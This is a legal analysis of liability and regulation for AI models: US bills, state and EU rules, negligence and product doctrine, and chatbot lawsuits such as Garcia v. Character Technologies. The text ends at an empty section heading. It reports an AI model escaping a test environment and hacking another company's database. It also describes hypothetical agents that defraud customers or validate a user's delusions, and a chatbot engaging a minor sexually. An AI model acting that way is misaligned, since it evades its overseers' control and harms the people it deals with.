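Senators Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced the AI LEAD Act in September 2025. It would let people sue AI developers in federal court on any of four grounds: careless design, careless warnings, a broken express promise, or a defect that made the system unreasonably dangerous. The last ground is strict liability, so it applies even if the developer took all possible care. The bill covers financial, reputational and emotional harm, which makes it broader than the European rules.

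A plaintiff who claims careless design would have to prove that a reasonable alternative design existed, unless the product's design was "manifestly unreasonable". The bill does not clearly apply this requirement to the strict liability claim. The cyclist's lawyer could therefore choose strict liability and argue that the cyclist need not prove an alternative. The provider would object that Congress cannot have meant to make strict liability easier to prove than carelessness. A court could also infer a defect from the kind of accident that defects ordinarily cause, much as the majority did for Escola.

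The definition of design includes a model's unexpected behaviour, so a developer cannot deny responsibility for it just because nobody planned it. But the definition also refers to "intended or known" characteristics, and a provider could argue that a behaviour nobody had noticed before the accident was neither.

The bill is easier on deployers than on developers. A deployer is liable as a developer if it substantially modifies the system or intentionally misuses it. Otherwise, a court must dismiss it from the case as long as the developer is present and able to pay. If the developer is insolvent or beyond the court's reach, the deployer is liable in its place. The six-person firm might itself be a developer, because it wrote the health application, and the bill counts an application as an AI system and anyone who designs or codes one as a developer.

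The bill would bar developers from using contracts with deployers to limit their liability unreasonably, and it would let states keep stronger protections. It would also apply to suits filed after it became law, even if the injury came earlier. Providers would object that they could not have priced or insured a risk that did not exist when they sold the model.

BillTrack50, a legislation tracker, lists the bill's last action as its referral to the Senate Judiciary Committee the day it was introduced. Three more senators became cosponsors in March 2026, according to PolicyRisk. The bill will lapse in January 2027 unless Congress passes it first.

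### A model bill for the states

Most American product law is state law, and the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, has drafted a bill for state legislatures to copy. Its *Frontier AI Product Liability Act* would classify the most capable models as products and their developers as manufacturers.

A developer qualifies as a frontier developer if it carries out a training run that uses more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. The draft puts that figure in brackets, so a state could choose another. A developer also qualifies if it develops, maintains or controls a frontier model, which the bill defines as one that works across at least two areas, such as language and planning, and could cause death, serious injury or major disruption if it operated without meaningful human control. A company could therefore fall below the computing threshold and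 still be covered. This prevents companies from avoiding the law through more efficient training, but a developer would find it much harder to predict how a court will judge its model's capabilities than to count operations.

A developer is not treated as the manufacturer if it proves that someone else substantially altered the model and that the alteration caused the harm. Ordinary fine-tuning and system prompts do not count as substantial alterations, nor do changes that the developer should have known the release would make possible. This last condition is severe for developers of open-weight models, because they know that users can remove the safeguards and so could seldom shift the blame to whoever removed them.

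Developers, distributors and deployers whose conduct helped cause the harm would be jointly liable. If the six-person firm had no money, the cyclist could collect full damages from the provider, which could then seek the firm's share. The institute's summary, *Against AI Personhood and Towards AI as a Product* (2026), says that liability falls only on frontier developers, not start-ups. The bill's rule on joint liability contradicts this, because the firm could be liable as a deployer.

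The bill would also void any contract term that makes a deployer or distributor cover a frontier developer's losses under the act. The reasoning is that a small firm cannot test or repair the underlying model, so shifting the cost to it removes the incentive for the developer, which can do both. But the rule would also stop a large hospital group with its own engineers from agreeing to cover those losses in exchange for, say, a lower price.

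To decide whether a model is defective, courts would consider how the developer tested it, how well its safeguards resist removal, and whether a person could realistically have stepped in to prevent the harm. These factors suit an AI agent that deletes files or moves money better than they suit medical advice. The woman could read the answer before acting on it, but she did not know enough to see that it was wrong. Many of the factors concern the developer's conduct, so a trial under this bill might look a lot like a negligence trial.

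Developers would have to keep test results, incident reports and logs of the model's behaviour for at least six years. If relevant records were missing, a court could assume they would have counted against the developer. This would help the cyclist find out whether the provider already knew about errors with sedatives. However, the logs might contain other people's private medical questions, and the bill has no privacy rules for them.

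### Misuse that no design can prevent

Product law does not require makers to design away every misuse, which critics say is impossible for a general-purpose model. Kitchen knives can injure people, for example, but a knife that could not cut a person would be useless in the kitchen. Under a risk-utility test, the plaintiff must identify a safer design whose benefits would have outweighed its drawbacks. The plaintiff cannot do this if a skilled attacker got past safeguards as good as anyone could reasonably build.

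The objection is stronger on foreseeability. The AI LEAD Act covers misuse that a developer could reasonably foresee, and a provider can foresee almost any misuse of a model in general terms. The foreseeability test therefore excludes very little, and liability depends almost entirely on comparing the model with an alternative design. A court that skipped this comparison could find all general-purpose models defective because criminals find them useful.

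American courts have rarely declared a whole category of product defective. The 1998 Restatement allows for this in extreme cases, such as a trick cigar that explodes in the smoker's face. The U.S. Senate bill's exception for manifestly unreasonable designs seems to follow the same idea. It might apply to a model sold mainly for harassing people, but not to one that answers chemistry questions for students and occasionally for someone planning a poisoning.

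In any case, the objection does not help the provider against the cyclist. The woman used a health application to ask a health question.

### Mushrooms, flight charts and horseradish

The other objection is that courts have rarely treated wrong information as a defective product. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people relied on *The Encyclopedia of Mushrooms* to choose wild mushrooms to eat, and both became so ill that they needed liver transplants. The Ninth Circuit refused to apply product liability. The judges reasoned that the book's paper and binding were a product but its ideas were not, and that strict liability for ideas might discourage authors from sharing them. Courts have rejected similar claims over travel guides, nursing textbooks and diet books.

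Flight charts are an exception. *Aetna v. Jeppesen* (1981) concerned an airliner that crashed on its way to Las Vegas. The approach chart showed the airport from above and from the side in two drawings that appeared to use the same scale but didn't. The Ninth Circuit treated the chart as a defective product. The *Winter* judges explained the difference by comparing a chart to a compass, a technical tool that people use directly, and the mushroom guide to a book about how to use a compass. They also suggested that software might count as a product when it fails to produce the result it was designed for.

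The answer about the allergy tablet has something in common with both the chart and the book. It consists of words about medicine, like a textbook. But the woman asked about two particular tablets and one drive, and acted on the reply without studying it and forming her own view, as a reader might with a book. Sharkey mentions an AI system that put someone in hospital by misidentifying a mushroom, and asks whether its output was more like the chart or the book.

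Sharkey would ask whether the reasons for product liability apply to a model, especially mass production and the risk of widespread harm. The Second Circuit took a similar approach to flight charts, stressing that they were not tailored to individual users. A provider could argue that a model is different because it writes each answer for a particular user. Sharkey replies that everyone starts from the same mass-marketed model, although she accepts that an agent trained on one law firm's past work looks more like a service. Her approach therefore covers a provider's general model more easily than a version built for one customer.

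In a similar European case, an Austrian newspaper advised readers to treat rheumatic pain by leaving grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours, when it should have written minutes. A reader who followed the advice suffered a toxic reaction. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that the bad advice did not make the newspaper a defective product. The new directive treats software as a product but still excludes information.

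A provider would compare the allergy answer to the horseradish column. The cyclist could reply that nobody wrote the answer in advance, and that a defective program produced it when it ran. The directive supports her to some extent, because one reason it gives for covering software is that running software can cause damage. The Future of Life Institute's bill would remove the doubt by treating a model's harmful outputs as part of the product. Without such a provision, American judges have to decide the question, as a federal court in Florida began to do in 2025 when it let product claims over a chatbot proceed.

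## The case for reasonable care and regulation instead

The Florida court had to treat the chatbot as a product before it could let the product claims proceed. Negligence law doesn't require that step, because anyone whose conduct creates a risk of physical injury ordinarily owes others reasonable care, whether they are selling a product, providing a service or storing something dangerous. Ramakrishnan argues that this breadth makes negligence the best general rule for foundation models, although he would extend it in two places. He doesn't think lawsuits are enough, partly because fear of them discourages providers from looking for risks. He also wants regulators to make sure providers investigate and reduce their models' dangers before anyone is hurt.

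### Harm without a sale

Product liability generally applies only to businesses that sell or commercially distribute a product. Ramakrishnan describes several ways a careless provider could cause harm without doing either.

If a provider secures a model's weights so poorly that an employee steals them and uses the model to kill people, the provider can be liable for negligence even though the employee committed the crime. In 2001 a letter containing anthrax killed Robert Stevens, who worked for a Florida newspaper publisher. His widow sued the federal government, alleging that the anthrax came from an Army laboratory. In 2008 the Florida Supreme Court ruled that a laboratory handling such material owes the public a duty to guard it against theft.

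Weights can also be stolen when a provider shares them. OpenAI staff, accompanied by armed guards, have carried weights to the Los Alamos nuclear laboratory in locked metal briefcases. If a provider sent a model to the government for classified testing without such precautions, a hostile state might intercept it. A provider might also give an outside tester a copy of a model it considers too risky to release. If the provider doesn't check the tester's security, a malicious insider there could steal the model.

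It is less clear whether product liability covers open release. Suppose a provider publishes a model's weights without testing whether the model encourages self-harm, and a teenager who downloads it is hurt. A court might treat the release as commercial distribution if the provider hoped it would help sell something else. A release with no commercial purpose would almost certainly fall outside product liability, but the provider would still owe reasonable care.

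A provider can also cause harm with a model that only it uses. Ramakrishnan imagines a provider that sends an AI sales agent onto message boards to advertise its chatbots. The agent tells a psychotic man that his delusions about his brother are true, and the man attacks the brother. Internal use has already led to one serious incident, in July 2026, when an OpenAI model escaped from a closed testing environment and hacked into another company's database.

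Courts could extend product liability to cover these cases, but doing so would expose people whom few would want to hold liable. Product liability usually applies to everyone in the chain of distribution. If it covered non-commercial releases, a hobbyist who built a free application on a downloaded model could be liable for defects that only the original developer could have found.

Courts could still apply product liability to the models that providers do sell. The provider in the allergy-tablet case sold API access, so the cyclist's claim doesn't depend on any of these examples. The examples show that we need negligence law whether or not courts treat models as products.

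### What a design test misses

Ramakrishnan also doubts that product law applies the right test to some models that providers do sell. The jury in a design case judges the product, rather than the company's conduct as it would in a negligence case.

The difference between a reasonable-care test and a design-defect test hardly matters if the provider instructed a model to please its users and the model then endorsed someone's delusions. It matters more if the harmful tendency emerged during training and the provider missed it because it tested too little. Nobody chose that tendency, so asking the jury to imagine another design is an indirect way of asking how much testing was enough.

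Monitoring fits product law even less well. Suppose a provider's software flags an account that seems to be planning a cyberattack, and the employee who should review it does nothing. The model may have no flaw. How much human review the provider needs depends on how well its software works, so a jury should consider the two together. If a separate model does the monitoring, a court applying product law would also have to decide whether that model is part of what the provider sold. The answer could depend on how the provider connected its computers, which has little to do with whether it was careful.

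Sharkey replies that a plaintiff in a product case can rely on the developer's choices about data and testing. Ramakrishnan accepts this but thinks the focus on design may still distract jurors. The AI LEAD Act would partly solve the problem by counting testing as part of design, although a human reviewer's lapse would still be hard to treat as part of design.

In many states an injured person can sue for both defective design and negligence, but courts often require the two verdicts to be consistent. In *Lambert v. General Motors* (1998), a California appeals court said that a jury couldn't find a car free of design defects and also find that General Motors had designed it negligently.

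Product law also developed around buyers, which can disadvantage everyone else. After the Oklahoma City bombing of 1995, victims sued the maker of fertiliser that they said the bomber had used. A federal appeals court rejected their product claim because the fertiliser was no less safe than a farmer would expect. Under negligence law, courts directly consider anyone whom careless conduct might foreseeably injure, including a cyclist who has never used the application.

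### Losses that negligence leaves out

Negligence law has a large gap of its own, since it seldom covers purely financial loss or emotional distress. Ramakrishnan imagines an AI sales agent that defrauds a customer because its developer failed to test it properly, and a chatbot that draws a child into sexual conversations and causes severe distress. Under the usual rules, neither victim could recover damages from the developer for negligence.

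The rule on financial loss dates back at least to *Ultramares v. Touche* (1931), in which accountants carelessly approved a company's accounts and a lender relied on them. New York's highest court held that the lender could not recover for negligence, because it had no contract or other special relationship with the accountants. Ramakrishnan compares the developer of a fraudulent agent to a stock trader whose escaped parrot utters what sound like market tips. The trader owes nothing to a listener who acts on them and loses money. Existing doctrine treats the two cases alike, although most people would see a great difference between the parrot and the agent.

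A general duty to avoid causing distress or financial loss would go too far. When OpenAI withdrew its GPT-4o model in 2025, some users compared their grief to losing a person, and such a duty might have let them sue. Ramakrishnan proposes a narrower duty for developers to take reasonable care not to release agents that do what would be a crime or an intentional wrong, such as fraud, if a person did it. Courts could also extend this duty to behaviour that violates clear expectations of safety.

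Some scholars would instead treat the model like an employee and make the developer answer for its wrongs. This would cover fraud, but a court would need a way to decide when a model had been careless. It might compare a diagnostic model's error rate with that of competent doctors. But if most doctors came to rely on the same model, its errors would set the standard.

The proposed duty would not help every victim of bad advice. If the six-person firm lost customers because its application gave wrong answers, its loss would be purely financial and not caused by anything resembling fraud, so the firm would have to rely on its contract with the provider. The cyclist doesn't need the new duty, because she was physically injured.

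### Proving that the provider was careless

The cyclist would have more trouble with proof. She might need an expert to examine how the provider tested its model on drug questions. If her injuries were worth $40,000 and the expert cost $60,000, few lawyers would take the case, however strong it was.

Critics have long doubted that courts could manage negligence cases about AI, but Ramakrishnan argues that courts don't need to understand every step inside a model, just as they don't need to understand a driver's brain. They can look at the developer's policies, its decision to release the model and how often accidents happen. The cases could still be expensive. Abraham and Rabin, two law professors writing about self-driving cars, predicted costly disputes over obscure engineering failures.

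He would reduce the cost with what he calls a behavioural malfunction doctrine. If a model behaved in a clearly flawed way, the plaintiff could take the case to a jury without further evidence that the developer had been careless. The jury could infer carelessness from the behaviour but wouldn't have to. A stronger version would make the developer prove it had been careful, much as courts once presumed negligence when a stagecoach passenger was hurt.

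It is difficult to decide what counts as a malfunction. Ramakrishnan suggests three tests: whether the behaviour would be a crime or intentional wrong if a person did it, whether it violated clear public expectations of safety, or whether it went against the developer's specific intentions. A chatbot that urges a child to commit suicide would probably qualify under all three. The answer about the allergy tablet did not resemble a crime, so the cyclist would have to argue that people expect a model to mention drowsiness, or that the provider had intended it to. The provider would call the answer an ordinary mistake of the kind everyone knows chatbots make.

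The cyclist must also show that the provider's carelessness caused her injury. Weil, a legal scholar who favours strict liability, points out that this can be very hard with an opaque model, because it may be unclear whether the tests a provider skipped would have revealed the error. Ramakrishnan answers that courts often relax this requirement when it would defeat a whole class of deserving claims. In *Zuchowicz v. United States* (1998), a hospital told a woman to take twice the maximum recommended dose of a drug, and she developed a fatal lung disease. Nobody could prove that the excess, rather than the drug itself, had caused the disease. The Second Circuit allowed her claim because the limit existed to prevent harm from overdoses, and that kind of harm had followed. The cyclist could make a similar argument if the provider had skipped its tests for dangerous drug combinations.

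### How much care is reasonable

A provider may object that it has little way to know in advance what "reasonable care" requires. The standard doesn't specify whether to test 1,000 questions about medicines or 100,000, or what error rate is acceptable. A jury decides only after someone has been hurt, and the next jury may decide differently.

Some scholars would look to the standards of a profession. Courts usually judge doctors by what competent doctors do, and accept more than one approach where experts disagree. Choi, in *AI Malpractice* (2024), considers a similar standard for people who build AI, but thinks strict liability is the better rule until society comes to depend on AI. After that, he would use the professional standard where experts still disagree and ordinary reasonable care where they have reached a consensus. Sharma, in *AI's Hippocratic Oath* (2025), would go further and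 turn AI engineering into a licensed profession. Engineers who owed duties to the public would have a stronger reason to refuse an employer's order to skip a safety test.

Professional standards work less well when a few companies employ most of the experts. If those companies all tested too little, inadequate testing would be normal practice. Under ordinary negligence law, following normal practice is not always a defense. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), two tugboats without working radios missed weather warnings and lost their barges in a storm. Few tug owners supplied radios at the time. Judge Learned Hand held the owners liable anyway, because an entire industry can be too slow to adopt a sensible precaution.

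Abraham and Sharkey, in the forthcoming *Untangling AI Liability*, would apply negligence to some AI harms, product liability or strict liability to others, and no liability to the rest. This lets the law treat a car crash differently from a false statement. But a general-purpose model can do many things in one conversation, so the parties would also argue over whether the allergy answer is a malfunctioning product or bad professional advice.

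### What the European Union requires of model providers

Regulation can answer some of these questions before an accident. The EU's AI Act has applied directly to providers of general-purpose models since August 2025. Article 53 requires them to keep technical documentation for regulators, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. They must also give businesses that build on their models enough information to understand what the models can and cannot do. This should help the six-person firm, which might not otherwise learn that the model confuses older and newer allergy tablets.

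Article 55 adds duties for models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 arithmetic operations has the capabilities that put it in this class. Providers of models in this class must test them, including with deliberate attacks, reduce any systemic risks, protect the models against theft, and report serious incidents. Open-weight providers are exempt from some of the documentation duties unless their models carry systemic risk.

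A customer can take on some of these duties by changing a model. Under guidelines the European Commission issued in July 2025, this generally happens if the change uses more than a third of the computing that trained the original. For a model trained with 3 × 10^25 operations, a customer would have to use more than 10^25. Ordinary fine-tuning uses far less, so nearly all customers stay below the threshold.

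Article 25 deals with finished systems and depends more on their purpose. If a hospital starts using a general chatbot to decide which emergency patients to treat first, it becomes the provider of a high-risk system, because the Act classes emergency triage as high-risk. The chatbot's original provider must then supply information and technical help, unless it had clearly ruled out high-risk uses. A provider could therefore avoid having to help by adding a sentence to its terms, while the hospital would still have to meet the high-risk duties. These high-risk rules were due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them, in many cases until December 2027.

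A code of practice, published in July 2025, explains how providers can meet the duties in Articles 53 and 55. Its safety chapter covers risks such as biological weapons, cyberattacks, large-scale manipulation and loss of control over a model. Companies that sign must set limits on acceptable risk, report to the regulator on each model and, in most cases, bring in outside evaluators. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Amazon signed the whole code. xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign. The code is voluntary, but companies that don't sign must show another way that they comply with the Act. The Commission has had the power to fine providers since August 2026.

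### California and New York

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect in January 2026 and relies mainly on disclosure. A large developer must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, follow it, and publish a report on each new model. The law also protects employees who report safety concerns. New York's RAISE Act began as a stricter bill that would have banned the release of models posing an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Amendments agreed with Governor Kathy Hochul removed the ban and brought the text close to California's.

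| | EU rules on systemic risk | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main threshold | 10^25 training operations | 10^26 operations and annual revenue above $500 million | 10^26 operations and annual revenue above $500 million |
| Time to report a serious incident | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the code | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours |
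| Maximum penalty | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| In force | Duties since August 2025, fines since August 2026 | Since January 2026 | From January 2027 |

The California law covers several of the cases that product liability misses. Its definition of catastrophic risk includes risks from storing a model and using it internally, and a large developer's plan must explain how the company protects unreleased weights. But a risk counts as catastrophic only if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The harm from an application that gives bad advice about allergy tablets is far below that level. Neither state law gives injured people a claim for damages, so the cyclist would still need to sue for negligence or under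 product liability.

### Proposals in Congress

The United States has no comparable federal law. The *AI Foundation Model Transparency Act of 2026* (U.S. House of Representatives), a bill introduced in March, would require the FTC to write disclosure rules for the largest models, covering everyday mistakes as well as disasters. Providers would have to explain, among other things, what precautions their models take with medical questions. A covered business that built its own model on another company's would have to link to the original disclosures and report any significant changes. Fully open-source models would be exempt.

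Most of the other proposals concentrate on catastrophic risk. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a 269-page draft bill that combined regular audits of the leading AI companies with a three-year freeze on state laws about AI development. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reports that House Democrats rejected it within hours. In July the sponsors introduced part of it separately as the FRONTIER Act. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) explains that the act's duties vary with the size of the developer and include independent audits and incident reports. Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) reports that House committees had approved 11 AI bills by mid-September, but none had reached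 the House floor.

Some senators want to write a duty of care into statute. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a September draft that combined such a duty with power to block unsafe models and override state AI laws. An earlier proposal, the TRUMP AMERICA AI Act, would have required developers to prevent and reduce foreseeable harm "to users". That wording might protect the woman who asked about the allergy tablet but not the cyclist she hit.

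In October, Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to lawmakers. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) summarises its main terms. Independent evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and assess companies and their models. If they found an imminent catastrophic risk, they would have to report it within 72 hours. The government could block a model only if it posed an imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The risk would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that had escaped its developer's control.

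Under the draft bill, the Commerce Department would need a court order to block a model. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, notes that the judge would owe no deference to the department or the evaluators, and would have to consider how blocking the model might harm its developer and users. The draft does not tell the judge to consider the harm from leaving the model available, although a judge could hardly ignore the danger that justified the case. A court hearing protects companies from a government that wants to punish them for political reasons, but it would delay action in an emergency.

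The draft bill was mainly about stopping the release or use of a dangerous model. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) and called for government power to block risky training. He also called for mandatory risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators working inside AI companies. Under his plan, companies would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

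Much of the disagreement in Congress is about state law. AI companies say that 50 sets of rules would be expensive and inconsistent. Opponents fear that Congress will replace state laws with something weaker. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation from a budget bill. In December President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, but an executive order cannot repeal them. The FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's draft would both override SB 53, the RAISE Act and a similar Illinois law, while leaving state child-safety laws in place. Hashim adds that Anthropic's draft would never let the Commerce Department set standards for evaluators or define what makes a model safe. If the federal rules became outdated, only Congress could change them, and states could not fill the gap.

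### Captured regulators and small fines

Ramakrishnan acknowledges that large companies may capture the people who regulate them. Most leading experts on frontier models work for the companies that build them, so regulators may depend on those companies for advice. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture". The usual fear is that big firms support expensive rules because small rivals cannot afford them. The California and New York laws mostly avoid this problem because their main duties apply only to developers with revenue above $500 million.

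Auditors are a more immediate concern. Anthropic's draft would let companies pay their own evaluators as long as the payment did not depend on the result, but a company could still choose a lenient evaluator the next time. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI, whom Hashim quotes, expects evaluators to compete by offering the cheapest and least demanding audits. The draft would let evaluators certify themselves, whereas the FRONTIER Act would license them. Licensing helps if the regulator is willing to revoke licences. The government would deal with the problem more directly by choosing the evaluators itself and charging the companies.

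The American penalties are also small. A fine of $1 million is 0.2% of revenue for the smallest company that SB 53's main duties cover, and a much smaller share for the leading providers. In Europe, a company with €20 billion in annual turnover could face a fine of €600 million. A disclosure law is also weak because the company writes the plan it must follow and can promise very little.

Published plans can still help injured people. If a provider said it would test every new model for dangerous drug advice and then skipped the test, the cyclist's lawyer could use the broken promise as evidence of carelessness. Her damages would be separate from any fine and would not depend on a regulator's willingness to act. Ramakrishnan wants to keep injury claims alongside regulation as a backstop in case regulators are captured or lack expertise.

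Congress could remove that backstop, perhaps unintentionally. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), a balloon catheter burst inside a patient during heart treatment. Federal law barred states from adding to the safety requirements for medical devices that the Food and Drug Administration had approved. The U.S. Supreme Court held that "requirements" included the duties that state courts enforce in injury cases, so the patient could not sue over the catheter's design. A similarly worded AI law that overrode state "requirements" might defeat both SB 53 and the cyclist's claim. After its draft leaked, Anthropic said the wording on state law was "not precise enough" and that it would revise it.

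## Whether courts see a product, a service or speech

Judges will decide which law governs injury claims like the cyclist's, unless Congress overrides those claims. If a court calls the model a product, the cyclist can sue over a defect. If it calls the model a service, she must prove carelessness. If it treats the answer about the allergy tablet as protected speech, the First Amendment may defeat either claim.

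American courts have begun to decide whether AI systems are products, services or speech, but mostly at an early stage of the cases. A company that is sued usually asks the judge to dismiss the case. The judge then assumes that the plaintiff's allegations are true and decides whether the law would provide a remedy. A plaintiff who wins at this stage can continue with the case but has not yet proved the allegations. An appeals court's holding binds the trial courts beneath it, but a trial judge's ruling does not bind other trial judges. Verdicts and settlements set no precedent, although they affect what companies expect to pay.

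### A chatbot's design and its words

Judge Anne Conway had to consider all three labels in *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc* (2025), in the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida. Character Technologies runs Character.AI, an app on which people chat with artificial characters. Megan Garcia sued the company over the death of her son, Sewell Setzer. According to her complaint, he began using the app in April 2023, when he was 14 and it was rated for ages 12 and over. He grew attached to a character from *Game of Thrones*, and his mental health and schoolwork declined. His therapist did not know about the app and suspected that social media was the cause. He died by suicide in February 2024, moments after exchanging messages with the character.

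Character Technologies argued that its app was a service. Florida follows the 1965 Restatement on strict liability, whose examples of products include a car, a water heater and a chair. In new situations, Florida's courts consider the purpose of strict liability and what other states have done. On that basis, they extended it to injured bystanders in 1976 and to companies that lease out goods in 1994. Both extensions would help someone like the cyclist, because she was a bystander and a provider that offers API access charges for the use of its model without selling copies.

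Conway accepted that ideas and words are not products. Courts had already rejected a claim that a video game inspired a player to stab a woman's son, and another over the game *Dungeons & Dragons*. But Conway also relied on *Brookes v. Lyft* (2022), in which a man hit by a Lyft driver blamed the ride-hailing app for distracting the driver. A Florida trial judge held that the app was a product because the alleged defect was in how it worked, not in any idea it conveyed.

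Garcia's complaint covered both the app's content and its design. She objected to sexual conversations and remarks about suicide. She also objected that the app did not check ages, gave users no way to exclude indecent content, and had characters that stuttered and appeared to type like real people. Conway let the product claims proceed where they arose from the app's design, but not where they arose from "ideas or expressions within the app".

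This distinction works well for an age check, which a jury can assess without reading any conversations, but it is harder to apply to what a model writes. Conway reasoned that the harmful conversations were possible only because of the alleged design defects, but a lawyer could say that about almost anything a model writes, since training shapes every answer. On a social network, by contrast, a judge can separate the company's features from its users' posts.

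In the allergy-tablet case, both sides could cite *Garcia*. The cyclist could point to the missing check for drug interactions, and the provider could point to the one false sentence.

Conway also let a negligence claim proceed. Florida law does not usually hold people responsible for preventing the suicide of someone not in their custody. But she found that the defendants owed a duty of care because, by releasing the app, they had created a foreseeable risk that they were in a position to control. That reasoning doesn't depend on the app being a product, so the case would have continued even if she had called it a service.

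### Whether a model's output is speech

The First Amendment protects the right to receive speech as well as the right to speak. Character Technologies relied on its users' right to receive its chatbots' output. Conway agreed that the company could raise this right on their behalf, much as a beer seller had once challenged a ban on sales to young men. But she was "not prepared to hold" at that stage that the output was speech.

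The company had compared its characters to those in video games, which the U.S. Supreme Court protected as speech in 2011. Conway thought the comparison incomplete because the company had not explained how a language model's strings of words express ideas as a game does. She drew on a 2024 opinion about social media in which Justice Amy Coney Barrett asked whether any human being makes an expressive choice when a platform uses a language model to decide which posts are "hateful" and remove them.

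The free-speech group FIRE objects that Conway's analysis was cursory. FIRE's *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc* points out that the First Amendment has defeated similar claims against other media for decades. The objection has some force. Someone who asks a model to explain a religious doctrine has much the same interest in reading the reply as in reading a book on the subject. A provider that trains its model to follow a published statement of values could also argue that its staff made expressive choices.

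Constitutional protection would not rule out all liability. People can be liable for lies that defraud or defame, and doctors can be liable for careless advice. A provider that claims an answer as its own expression would also struggle to invoke Section 230, which covers only content that someone else supplied. Character Technologies avoided that problem by relying on its users' free-speech rights.

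No appeals court reviewed Conway's reasoning. A company that loses a motion to dismiss in federal court has no automatic right to appeal immediately, and in July 2025 Conway refused to certify an early appeal. Character Technologies and Google, another defendant, then agreed "in principle" to settle this and other families' suits, as Nolan reported in *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides* (2026). The court dismissed Garcia's case in January 2026 and gave the parties 90 days to complete the settlement or ask to reopen the case, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026). No jury considered whether the app was defective or had caused the boy's death.

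### The split over other software

Judges had disagreed about apps and websites before anyone sued over a chatbot. The table sets *Garcia* beside the main decisions on other software.

| Case | Kind of decision | Was the software a product? |
|---|---|---|
| *Jacobs v. Meta*, California trial court, March 2023 | Dismissal of a design claim | No, Facebook was closer to a service |
| State social media cases, Los Angeles, October 2023 | Ruling before trial | No, but negligence claims could proceed |
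| Federal social media cases, California, November 2023 | Ruling before trial | Possibly, depending on the feature |
| *Ameer v. Lyft*, Missouri, March 2025 | Appellate holding that claims could proceed | Yes, for the purpose of stating a claim |
| *Garcia*, Florida, May 2025 | Ruling before trial, then settlement | Yes, as far as the claims concerned design |
| *K.G.M. v. Meta*, California, March 2026 | Jury verdict of negligence | No, so the jury never considered product claims |

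The two rulings from late 2023 came from separate proceedings over harm to young users of Facebook, Instagram, Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube. DLA Piper's *Navigating the digital dilemma* (2024) describes the federal proceeding, which combined hundreds of suits by young people, school districts and state attorneys general. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers asked whether each feature the plaintiffs challenged was more like a tangible object or more like ideas and expression. She declined to decide whether a whole platform was a product.

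In the Los Angeles proceeding, Judge Carolyn Kuhl considered each platform as a whole and concluded that none was a product. A later order, *Court's Ruling re Defendants' Motion to Strike* (2024), explains that she rejected the product claims but kept the negligence claim against every company and a fraudulent concealment claim against Meta. The disagreement therefore changed what the plaintiffs had to prove but did not end either set of cases.

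Gonzalez Rogers's method would suit a chatbot's parental controls or age checks. It would be less useful for a chatbot's tendency to flatter people, because the flattery appears only in the words the model produces. Kuhl's method is simpler, but it lets a company avoid strict liability for a faulty feature by placing that feature inside a larger service.

*Jacobs* is weaker support for AI providers than it first appears. The judge called Facebook a service because it connects its users, but a model that answers a medical question does not connect the person asking to anyone else. The judge also did not consider whether Facebook's recommendation algorithm might itself be a product.

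The only appellate holding in the table comes from the Missouri Court of Appeals' *Rochelle Ameer v. Lyft, Inc* (2025). Minors fraudulently requested a ride through Lyft's app, then shot and killed the driver who responded. The trial judge dismissed both the product and negligence claims, but the appeals court revived them. Illinois Lawyer Now's *Missouri State Appellate Panel Allows Plaintiff to State a Claim* (2025) explains that Lyft had allegedly introduced ways to verify passengers' identity in other states. If the plaintiff can prove that, it would be good evidence that a safer design was available.

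One of the three Missouri judges dissented in part. The majority only allowed the claims to proceed, and its holding doesn't bind courts in other states. The case concerned a missing identity check, so the judges did not have to decide whether misleading words can be a defect.

A jury has ruled against social media companies, but it did not decide whether their platforms are products. In November 2025 a California judge refused to rule for the companies on Section 230 and sent three cases to trial as tests for the rest, as Atkins reported in *Social Media Apps Must Face Jury After Section 230 Loss* (2025). In March 2026 the jury in *K.G.M. v. Meta* found that Meta and YouTube had been negligent in designing addictive features. SCOCAblog's *The platform is the product* argues that California should still extend product liability to platforms, because the court had kept the product claims from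 the jury.

The verdict shows that plaintiffs can win a case about software design by proving ordinary negligence, but it is less encouraging for the cyclist. Thousands of similar suits are pending in California, so lawyers can spread the cost of experts and documents over many clients. Her claim is not part of such a group and may be too small to pay for an expert. Meta's settlement with state attorneys general in August 2026 resolved another group of claims without deciding whether a platform is a product.

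### The claims against OpenAI

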